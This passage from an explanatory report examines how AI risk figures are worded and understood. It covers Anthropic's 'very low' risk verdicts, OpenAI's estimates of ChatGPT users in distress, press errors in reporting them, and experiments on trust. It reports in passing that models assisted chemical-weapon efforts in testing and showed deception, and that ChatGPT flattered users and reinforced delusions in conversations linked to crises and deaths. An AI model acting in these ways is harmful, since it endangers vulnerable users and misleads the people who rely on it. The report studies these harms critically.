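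*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that numbers can also mislead, because people tend to trust a quantified estimate more than a verbal one, even when the number is only a guess. It adds that a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to justify it to the public. This is a good objection to a bare number, but an official who relied on "very low" would need the same justification and would have less to examine.

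CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a die to show how a single probability can hide uncertainty. If you have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But the hidden sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the true chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. Stating that range shows how much is unknown. If a company's experts can't agree on one probability, the company could publish the range of their answers.

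Another compromise is to define the words. In *AIS terminology proposal*, Egg Syntax (2024) suggested that AI safety researchers adopt the probability terms of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. On that scale, "very unlikely" means at most 10%, and the lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", means at most 1%. Risk reports would need a finer scale, because a 1% chance of the worst disasters would be intolerably high.

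Probability estimates would be most useful for the individual steps of an argument. Nobody can check a forecast of one catastrophe in 100,000 years by waiting, but the 16 employees could each have estimated the probability that the model would replace a junior researcher within three months. Anthropic could then have compared their answers with what happened and, over several models, learned how far to trust such surveys.

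### What journalists and officials repeated

Journalists have read these documents very differently. In February 2026, SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) paired an alarming headline with an opening paragraph that included the verdict of very low risk. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* also led with the test findings. It quoted Anthropic's statement that its models had supported "in small ways" efforts to develop chemical weapons, but NDTV's own summary said only that the AI had assisted in developing them. In August, Axios accurately reported the change in the verdict, writing that the risks were still low but not as low as before.

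Small differences in wording are easy to miss. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) said that the risk from automated research "stays at 'low'", although Anthropic's February table had rated it "very low". The mistake is understandable because Anthropic used both terms for this risk in February.

Readers can also confuse a verdict on present models with a forecast about AI in general. In September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" (TechRadar, *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*). His estimate doesn't contradict a verdict of "very low" risk, because it concerns the future of AI as a whole, while the risk reports cover one company's current models.

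There is little public evidence that officials have relied on the verdicts, though this may change as laws begin to require such documents. Casar's letter shows that at least one legislator wants logs rather than assurances. No one seems to have asked people who read that the risk is "very low" how likely they think a catastrophe is. Even if someone did, it would be hard to tell whether those readers had misunderstood Anthropic, because the company has never said what probability it means by the phrase.

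## OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT users in mental distress

Mental distress among chatbot users is common enough to count, unlike AI catastrophes, and the companies have records of the conversations in which it appears. In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis in a typical week.

### The estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three kinds of distress. The counts below come from applying its percentages to 800 million weekly users, the total that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced earlier that month.

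| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can fall into several categories, so adding the rows can count some people more than once. Together, the categories cover between 1.2 million and about 3 million people. The two percentages on suicide use different definitions: the share of users includes only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. The 1.2 million figure therefore leaves out people who only hinted at suicidal thoughts.

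OpenAI also reported that an update on 3 October had improved ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5. The company compared how often responses fell short of its guidelines before and after the update.

| | Real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | Clinicians' ratings, compared with the older GPT-4o | Failures in automated tests, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 73% → 8% |
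| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 23% → 9% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% → 3% |

In the subtitle of its post, OpenAI reported that bad responses in real use had fallen by 65% to 80%. The clinicians who rated more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations found smaller improvements, but they compared GPT-5 with a different baseline model. They agreed with each other on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing if half the responses were bad.

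The automated tests exaggerate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the new tests on mental health and emotional reliance used cases that existing models had handled badly. The August model was therefore bound to do poorly on them, and its successor could do much better without improving as much in ordinary conversations.

OpenAI didn't publish how often ChatGPT's responses to distressed users fell short in real use before the update. A 65% reduction would leave 3.5% of responses falling short if the earlier rate was 10%, but only 0.35% if it was 1%. A parent deciding whether a teenager should confide in ChatGPT would want to know the actual rate.

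### A small percentage and a million people

OpenAI gave only percentages and called these conversations "extremely rare", and journalists converted the percentages into numbers of people. An estimated 0.15% of 800 million users is 1.2 million people, or about one user in 670. These figures are equivalent, but experiments suggest that the choice of format can change how large a risk seems. The percentage is better for judging how common such conversations are, and the count for planning help for the people who might need it.

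Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* printed both the percentages and the counts, and called the counts "disturbingly large in absolute terms". Dataconomy (2025) put the 0.15% in its headline and the million people in the text. WIRED's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025) used counts, but at first combined users who might be suicidal with those who might be emotionally reliant, and separated the two groups the next day.

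In *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering*, Landymore drew on WIRED's calculations and wrote that 2.4 million people were confiding suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. That is twice the correct number and equals the sum of the two categories, so the mistake probably came from WIRED's combined figure. To Vima printed 0.7% instead of 0.07% for psychosis and mania, but readers could have caught the error because it also gave the count as about 600,000, and 0.7% would be 5.6 million. MyJoyOnline included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, although the share for suicidal planning alone is twice that.

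A Sky News story on V2 Radio's website made a less obvious mistake. It noted that GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 91% of test conversations on suicide and self-harm, and inferred that tens of thousands of people might be seeing content that could make their problems worse. But OpenAI had chosen those conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and it warned that the error rates didn't represent ordinary use. For GPT-5.4, failure rates in a similar test were at least 60 times as high as in real use. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's failure rate in ordinary use, so the true number of people affected could still be in the tens of thousands.

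The percentages have also stayed in use after the conditions in which OpenAI measured them changed. In August 2026, Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15% to 900 million users and got 1.35 million people a week. The calculation assumes the share had stayed the same for ten months, although OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially.

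### Why small detection errors matter

OpenAI hasn't explained in detail how it detects distress, although it told WIRED that it can take a user's chat history into account. Any detector will miss some people and wrongly flag others, such as a novelist whose character is planning suicide. As with the sepsis alerts, wrong flags can outnumber right ones, and both count towards the share of users flagged:

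share flagged = (share in distress × share of them detected) + (share not in distress × false alarm rate)

Suppose four detectors each find 80% of the users who really express suicidal plans, and the company publishes the share of users its detector flags. In this invented example, each detector would flag about 0.15% of users, or 1,500 per million.

| False alarm rate | Correct flags per million users | Wrong flags per million users | Real cases per million users | Real cases among 800 million users |
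|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,500 | 0 | 1,875 | 1.5 million |
| 0.05% | 1,000 | 500 | 1,250 | 1 million |
| 0.10% | 500 | 1,000 | 625 | 500,000 |
| 0.14% | 100 | 1,400 | 125 | 100,000 |

The last detector correctly classifies 99.86% of the users who have no suicidal plans, but its headline figure would be about twelve times too high. Missed cases lower the figure. If there were 3 million real cases, a detector that found only 40% of them and raised no false alarms would also produce 0.15%.

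OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its method, like a test for a rare disease, has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases. It may have corrected its estimates for these errors, for example by having people read a sample of conversations, but it didn't publish its false positive rate or the share of real cases it misses. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI by writing ideal responses, rating the model's answers and advising on its approach. OpenAI doesn't mention them checking whether flagged users were really in crisis, so their involvement is better evidence for the claims about responses than for the number of people in distress.

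### Whether ChatGPT causes the distress

In OpenAI's figures, a person who was suicidal before opening ChatGPT counts the same as someone the chatbot made worse or someone it persuaded to call a helpline. Many people turn to chatbots because they are already struggling. Stanford SPIRALS, a research project on delusional conversations with chatbots, cites a survey of 2,000 US adults in which 24% had used language models for mental health purposes.

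Hawaii Public Radio reported on Sophie Rottenberg, who confided in ChatGPT for months before she died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her therapist hadn't known she was suicidal. A weekly count of users in distress could include someone like her, but it couldn't show whether the chatbot had made her death more or less likely.

The figures also lack a baseline. Platformer set them beside an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, but that estimate covers a whole year and includes thoughts that people might never type into a chatbot. If 1.2 million users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million (the same people every week) to 62 million (different people every week). A fair comparison would ask ChatGPT users and similar non-users the same questions. Even then, researchers would have to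 allow for the possibility that distress leads people to chatbots.

Some readers nonetheless took the estimates as evidence that ChatGPT was causing the distress. A caption on Landymore's article described them as perhaps the clearest insight yet into psychosis "being caused by ChatGPT". OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, includes an AI-generated note that OpenAI's data show "a direct or indirect causal link" between ChatGPT and serious harm, though the data do not show one. AI Incident Database's *Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions* recorded the whole estimate as a single incident and grouped it with a lawsuit that Florida later filed against OpenAI.

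Individual conversations are better evidence than aggregate figures that a chatbot can make someone worse. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Altman had said serious problems could affect "a very small percentage" of mentally fragile users. Clinicians told the newspaper that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Both figures could be right, because the clinicians' figure is for people who might be vulnerable, while OpenAI's 0.07% is for users who show signs of psychosis or mania in one week.

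### Steven Adler's call for proof

Two weeks before OpenAI published the estimates, Altman said the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults. Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI for four years and once led its product safety team, replied in the New York Times the day after the estimates came out. Futurism reported that he had "major questions" about whether the company had fixed the problems. In an interview quoted by GMX, he asked what the public could do "other than take the AI companies at their word".

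Adler objected that OpenAI had published its rates "without comparison to rates from the past few months", according to Deepfake Watch. He wanted regular reports on mental health, perhaps every quarter, and pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish such reports on other safety matters (DT Next's *Moral hazard*).

OpenAI compared ChatGPT's responses in August and October, but it gave no earlier figure for the share of users in distress. Even a series of such figures would be hard to interpret. The share could fall because ChatGPT had stopped encouraging delusions, because troubled users had left, or because OpenAI had changed its detector. OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these. It could reduce that problem by also running each new detector on a sample of older conversations and publishing both results.

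Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes an earlier warning from Adler that AI companies tend to publish information suggesting they handle mental health well. OpenAI's claimed improvement of 65% to 80% fits that description. Its estimates of users in distress fit less well, since the company's critics drew their most alarming headlines from them.

In a critique published by Georgetown Law (2025), three former officials of US consumer protection agencies wrote that OpenAI hadn't described its method in detail or promised regular updates, and that it was unclear how independent its clinicians were. They also said OpenAI hadn't explained why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse. The last criticism is only partly fair, since OpenAI said it started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. The former officials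 also asked for consistent measurements over time, and that request is harder to answer.

### Later reports and outside tests

Casey Newton of Platformer hoped for updated data within six months to a year. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published new estimates of the three shares since then, but it has released other figures.

- Responses: in long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed OpenAI's policies about 99% of the time, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.
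- Teenagers: OpenAI's first report on teen use, in October 2026, put average use at under 15 minutes a day. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) adds that fewer than 2% talked to ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break.
- Violence: OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown.

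The average for teenagers gives little information about the few who rely on ChatGPT most. OpenAI also reported that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. Without a comparison group that saw no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway.

OpenAI may now be collecting better evidence about its detector. *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), the Japanese version of an announcement from May, describes an optional feature that can alert a user's friend or relative to a serious risk of self-harm. Both automated systems and trained reviewers assess the risk, so the company could calculate how often reviewers reject an automated warning. That rate would help outsiders judge how often the detector raises false alarms, but not how many cases it misses.

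Other companies publish test results, such as those on suicide and self-harm in Anthropic's system cards, but a test score can't be converted into a number of users in distress.

Outside researchers have checked some of OpenAI's claims about how its models respond. Digital Trends reports that researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and that Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions. Both findings support the claim that the models have improved, although the studies tested later versions than the October 2025 update.

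Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, got a worse result when it tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers with more than a dozen accounts. Alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that much of the testing may have ended too early. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough. A test of this size can show that alerts fail, but it is too small to estimate how often they fail for real families.

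None of these tests can check the 0.15% figure, because outside researchers don't have a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. Stanford SPIRALS repeats OpenAI's estimate of more than a million users a week but doesn't independently confirm it.

### Lawsuits, bills and subpoenas

There is no clear public evidence that a court has relied on the estimates. Digital Trends counted at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, and Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that eight US states are suing OpenAI. Such cases usually depend on what ChatGPT told a particular person and whether it contributed to the harm, which a worldwide percentage can't establish. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility for the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, and blamed his misuse of the product.

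The estimates could help a plaintiff argue that OpenAI knew many vulnerable people were using ChatGPT. But Raine died in April 2025, six months before OpenAI published the estimates, so his family would need evidence of what the company knew earlier. Another plaintiff, Michael Lines, says ChatGPT worsened his manic delusions, and he wants a court to stop OpenAI from marketing its products without suitable safety disclosures (The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*).

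Legislators were already responding to reports of harm when the estimates appeared. Raicu mentions the GUARD Act, which a bipartisan group of US senators introduced that autumn, as one proposed answer to chatbot psychosis, but doesn't suggest that the estimates prompted it.

State investigators may have the best chance of checking OpenAI's figures. The Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of user safety. The states could ask for the detector's error rates and for estimates from earlier months, though they might never make the answers public.

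## Experiments that give people risk information about AI

The field cases cannot prove that a safety report caused anyone's belief. Several Norwegian Tesla drivers quoted the company's safety report, but they were already enthusiasts. People who have ridden in driverless cars trust them more, but those who already trust the cars are also more likely to ride in them. People who read risk reports probably differ from those who don't, and have usually read other things about AI.

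When researchers randomly assign people to read a report or not, the two groups will on average be alike in age, politics, enthusiasm for technology and everything else. Any later difference in belief must then come from the report or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how often chance would produce a difference that large. These experiments are less realistic than everyday reading, because participants usually read the material once, for a small fee, and have little at stake.

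### Warnings about health advice

Chatbots usually display a short disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested fuller warnings on 500 US adults from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. A comparison group of 116 saw only the disclaimer. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example of a bad chatbot answer to a health question. Some people got cards about general AI risks, and others got cards about risks specific to health. Some participants also read about how language models work and why that leads to errors. Everyone then saw the same five scripted chats, about diabetes, depression, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

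| Outcome, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Disclaimer only | Fuller warnings | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 | −0.45 |
| Confidence in deciding when to rely on AI | 3.97 | 3.85 | −0.14 |

The average person who read the warnings trusted AI less than about two thirds of the comparison group did (d = −0.45). The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.66 to −0.24, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. People's confidence about when to rely on AI fell slightly, although the researchers had predicted that warnings would raise it, and the drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.227).

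Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones did (d = −0.26). Explaining how language models work may have lowered it a little further, but that result was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). The warnings also made people less inclined to prefer AI to a web search for medical questions (d = −0.29) and for help living with a condition (d = −0.30). They barely changed preferences for companionship, the only task for which every group preferred AI.

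Results also differed by knowledge of AI, which the researchers measured with two quiz questions. In the comparison group, the people who knew least trusted AI most and felt surest about when to rely on it. The warnings lowered their trust the most, bringing it closer to that of better-informed people. Only participants with high quiz scores became more confident after the warnings, while people who don't enjoy analytical thinking became less confident. Zhou and colleagues ran at least ten tests of this kind, so one or two could have been positive by chance. Only the link between knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

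Participants' written comments may explain why confidence did not rise. Many wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

The comparison group did not see the cards, so some of the fall in trust may come from spending several minutes thinking about danger, whatever the cards contained. The researchers also measured trust only once, shortly after the warnings, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

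### Why lower trust is not a more accurate belief

Zhou and colleagues describe their warnings as correcting misplaced trust. That is plausible for the people who knew least, but the experiment can't establish it. The researchers did not ask participants to estimate how often a chatbot's health advice is wrong, so they had nothing to compare with a real error rate.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot gives harmful advice in 5% of its answers, and two people read the same warning.

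| | Estimate before | Estimate after | Belief error before | Belief error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 1% | 4% | 4 points | 1 point |
| Second reader | 6% | 15% | 1 point | 10 points |

Both readers would report less trust, so researchers measuring trust would count the warning as a success in each case. But only the first reader is better informed, and the second may now ignore good advice.

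The cards showed bad answers without giving their frequency, so they did little to help participants estimate the risk. One participant objected that the AI in the examples was much worse than any they had used. Another took a privacy example to mean that a chatbot could retrieve a real person's medical records. Zhou and colleagues argue that no one can reliably estimate how often a prompt leads to harm. That may be right for health advice, but it is too pessimistic for some kinds of failure, since OpenAI's simulations of deployment typically came within a factor of 1.5 of the rates its grader later found in ChatGPT.

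*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that helping people judge an AI can overcorrect their trust in it. In the first experiment, 126 people chose which of three cities a photograph showed, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Each piece of advice came with a confidence score, which averaged 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group. When the scores overstated the AI's accuracy, only 26% of participants noticed, and they followed more wrong advice. When the scores understated it, 29% noticed, and they rejected more good advice. The AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its average confidence matched its accuracy, but by only about 7 points in the other two groups.

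In a second experiment, also with 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on their practice answers. About three quarters of participants now recognised the problem. But participants' trust in the AI's accuracy also fell, by about 1.0 standard deviation when it was overconfident and 0.7 when it was underconfident, although it was still right 70% of the time. They rejected good advice as a result, and their overall performance did not improve significantly. When the AI's confidence was accurate, trust stayed almost the same after participants received the same help. People seem to have taken inaccurate confidence scores as evidence that the answers were worse too.

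These falls in trust come from comparing two separate experiments, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to get help or not. This makes the size of the falls less certain than the differences between groups within each experiment.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reach a similar conclusion from 22 studies of how people use AI advice. A person can trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or distrust it and still follow it. To learn whether people rely on AI appropriately, researchers have to check whether they accept its correct advice and reject its mistakes. Even that doesn't quite measure belief about risk, since someone can spot individual mistakes without knowing how common they are.

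### Information before and during use

In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025) tested whether statistics about automated driving still matter once people have seen a car drive itself. They analysed data from 70 mostly young people recruited through university email. One group read that self-driving cars had 9.1 accidents per million miles, against 4.1 for human drivers. Another read that human error causes 94% of serious crashes and that automation could save lives. Both groups also watched a matching video. A third group received no risk information.

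The messages had a large immediate effect on trust, explaining about 43% of the variation between participants (eta squared = 0.426). Everyone then watched recordings of two real drives. In one, the car performed perfectly. In the other, it couldn't get through a construction zone, and a remote assistant gave it the wrong guidance. Afterward, the messages no longer had a significant effect on trust or on how risky the cars seemed.

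| Average trust after watching, on a scale of 1 to 7 | High-risk message | Low-risk message | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive with errors | 3.22 | 3.49 | 3.39 |
| Drive without errors | 5.12 | 5.35 | 5.18 |

With only about 23 people per group, the study could have missed a small lasting effect. The main analysis of trust also adjusted for the trust people reported straight after reading the messages, which would hide any effect the messages had through that initial trust. But in the table's unadjusted averages, seeing a perfect drive instead of a faulty one changed trust by nearly two points, while reading the reassuring message instead of the alarming one changed it by about a quarter of a point.

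One drive is almost no evidence about a crash rate, so if people relied on it instead of a statistic based on many miles, their beliefs did not necessarily become more accurate. The statistic could also mislead. The perfect drive was in a Waymo, and the Insurance Institute's study found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. People who trusted that car less because of the high-risk message had probably moved further from the evidence.

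Warnings can also appear while people are using a system. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension with 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks. A second AI model, by default from a different company, read each exchange and flagged any of 14 kinds of problem, such as flattery, unjustified certainty or a possibly invented fact. Nearly all participants reported becoming more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily lead to a noticeable change in behaviour.

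One participant concluded that chatbots "may be inaccurate more often than I had previously thought". Whether this belief about risk is more accurate than the participant's earlier one depends on how accurate the flags were. If false flags outnumber correct ones, as they can with any detector of rare failures, users could come to think the chatbot is wrong more often than it is.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

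A stated accuracy score is about the simplest kind of aggregate safety report, and researchers have tested its effects more directly than those of most other kinds. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach gave 1,994 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, details of 40 speed dates. Participants predicted whether one person would want to see the other again, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some had read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others had read no figure. Everyone saw the same model predictions. Halfway through, participants saw their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80%.

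| Share of variation explained by the stated accuracy | Before seeing the real accuracy | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| How often people's final answers matched the model's | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| How often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Trust that people reported | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The effects were small but clear. Before the feedback, people followed the model more if they had read a figure of 90% or 95%, while figures of 60% and 70% had about the same effect as no figure. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

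Yin and colleagues then varied the model's real performance. In a second experiment, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. It still affected participants after they saw the model get everything right, but had no detectable effect after they saw it get only 55% right. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, observed performance changed how often people followed the model, whatever its stated accuracy. This time the stated accuracy had some influence even after poor performance, perhaps because the gap between the stated figures was wider (50% against 90%).

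Direct experience can therefore weaken the influence of a misleading figure, but deployers don't always get such clear feedback. A nurse using a sepsis program isn't shown its true accuracy after 20 patients, and the cases it misses are hard to notice. An inflated vendor figure could therefore influence staff for much longer than it did in the experiment.

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found no such influence in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*. They asked 281 people to predict the outcome of ten loan applications with an AI's help. One group saw only the AI's advice, a second also read that the AI was 75% accurate, and a third read both that figure and an analogy to a vaccine, a weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains. Neither the figure nor the analogies significantly changed how much people relied on the AI, and the differences in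 overall trust between groups were close to zero (eta squared 0.00, p = 0.979).

The two sets of results are compatible, because Yin and colleagues also found that a stated accuracy of 70% made little difference. Participants in the loan experiment would have done better by relying more on the AI, which was right in seven cases out of ten, while they were right only 52% of the time. They did not do so, and He and colleagues suspect that they overestimated their own skill. If so, a buyer can understand an accuracy score and still make a poor decision by misjudging how well people do without the AI. A follow-up experiment with 248 people confirmed that analogies were not enough to make people rely on the AI appropriately.

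### Certificates and labels

A certificate gives people somebody's approval instead of a number. Zhou and colleagues summarise two studies of certificates and labels from 2026. In one, by Wischnewski and colleagues, certificates raised people's trust before they had used an AI system and reduced their vigilance, though the effect depended on their later experience. In the other, by Pfeuffer, labels describing AI products as trustworthy increased trust, acceptance and intention to use the products, and the effect depended on how much people knew about AI.

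Extra trust in a certified system is justified if the system is better, but the benefit can disappear if staff check it less carefully. Suppose an ordinary tool makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases and staff catch 60% of them, which leaves 20. A certified tool makes only 30, but staff relax their checks and catch 30%, which leaves 21. In this invented example, patients are no safer with the certified tool, even though its certificate is accurate.

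### Percentages, counts and probability words

Equivalent numbers can lead to different decisions. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient. 21% refused when told the patient had a 20% chance of being violent, but 41% refused when told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would be violent. Unlike a percentage, a count may bring actual violent people to mind. The same effect could make "1.2 million ChatGPT users" sound more alarming than "0.15% of ChatGPT users".

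Researchers have tested this difference with AI, though for accuracy instead of harm. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a model helped people detect deception. Any statement of the model's accuracy raised trust in its predictions, even when the figure was 50%, which is no better than chance. Explaining the accuracy as a frequency reduced trust, and a stated accuracy of 50% then had almost the same effect as no statement, as it should. The frequency wording therefore seems to have corrected a mistake in this case, although Yin and colleagues did not find that low stated accuracies raised trust.

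Adding an analogy to a risk figure can change how serious the risk seems more than a ninefold difference in the risk itself does. In earlier research by Barilli and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, people rated a risk of 1 in 100 at 3.5 on a seven-point scale and a risk of 1 in 900 at 3.1. Adding an analogy lowered the ratings to 2.5 and 2.1.

Probability words are easier to misread, even when their publisher defines them, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers what such words meant in sentences from IPCC reports. The volunteers' answers differed substantially from the official definitions, even when they could look the definitions up, and the differences were related to their views on climate change.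 In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the research in 24 countries. Readers typically chose numbers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they thought "very unlikely" events were more likely than the IPCC meant. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought readers' answers closer to the official meaning.

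If people read AI risk reports the way they read climate reports, they would overestimate the probability a developer means by "very low", and those who already fear AI might do so most. Climate research can't establish this. Some experiments have tested verbal uncertainty with AI. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models expressed doubt about their answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", which reduced people's overreliance on them. But doubt about one answer is different from a judgment about a whole system's risk. None of the AI experiments described here gave people a phrase such as "very unlikely" and asked what probability it meant.

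### Who takes part

Most of this evidence comes from members of the public rather than people who buy or regulate AI. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. About a third of the studies used a simulated AI, and nearly half gave people tasks unrelated to their expertise.

Hospital buyers and safety officials could respond differently because they have more time and technical help and can ask a vendor for more evidence. In the experiment on health warnings, people's knowledge of AI changed how they responded, which is also some reason to expect a difference. But wording can still affect experts, as it did when forensic clinicians made decisions about discharge. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how the public might react to a warning than about what a procurement committee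 would do with a model card.

### How to measure belief error directly

The simplest way to measure errors in people's beliefs is to ask for an estimate and compare it with a known answer. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked 107 people on Mechanical Turk to check a system that detected faces in photographs. The system was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds, and participants estimated its accuracy after each round. Their estimates fell between the first round and the third. In two further experiments, a system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Estimates rose over time in these experiments, though the real accuracy again did not change.

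Researchers could use the same measure to test a published safety report. Epic's first sepsis model would be a good subject, because the Michigan study provides an independent answer. Hospital staff who help choose software would read about the program without its name, so that they couldn't recall or look up the result. The researchers would describe Michigan's patients and alert threshold to everyone and randomly give each person one of four versions:

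- A description of the program with no performance figures.
- The description and the developer's AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.
- The same figures, with a note that the developer had identified sepsis from billing codes and that the model used antibiotic orders as an input.
- The developer's figures and an independent test from a different hospital, so that nobody could simply copy the answer.

Each participant would then estimate how many of 100 patients with sepsis would trigger an alert. The best independent estimate for Michigan is 33. An answer of 75 would be a belief error of 42 points, and an answer of 20 would be an error of 13 points in the other direction. If the average error were 42 points with the developer's figures alone and 22 with the note about billing codes, the note would have reduced the error by almost half.

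Researchers should calculate each participant's error before averaging. If the correct answer were 33%, and half the participants answered 3% and the other half 63%, the average answer would be correct even though everyone was wrong by 30 percentage points. For rare harms, researchers should compare ratios instead of differences, because mistaking a risk of one in a million for one in a thousand is a thousandfold error but a difference of only about 0.1 percentage points.

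The experiment would need about 230 people per group, or more than 900 in total, to have a 90% chance of detecting a modest effect (d = 0.3) between any two versions. Recruiting that many hospital buyers would be difficult, so researchers might have to recruit from several countries or settle for detecting only larger effects. They should also ask participants whether they would buy the program and how closely staff should check it, because a more accurate estimate helps patients little unless it changes one of those decisions. Asking the same questions again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

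## Laws that require incident reports

However clearly a safety report is written, readers can't learn from it about failures the company kept to itself. Some governments now require developers of general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, to report certain failures to the state, much as the Standing General Order does for crashes of automated vehicles. Only China, the European Union, South Korea and California had adopted such rules by November 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026).

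Incident-reporting laws cover different events, so counts of the reports made under them aren't comparable. China requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government, which may have nothing to do with safety. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" to national regulators, and lets them send a first report quickly and add details later. Wei and Heim find the Act's definition of an incident somewhat ambiguous.

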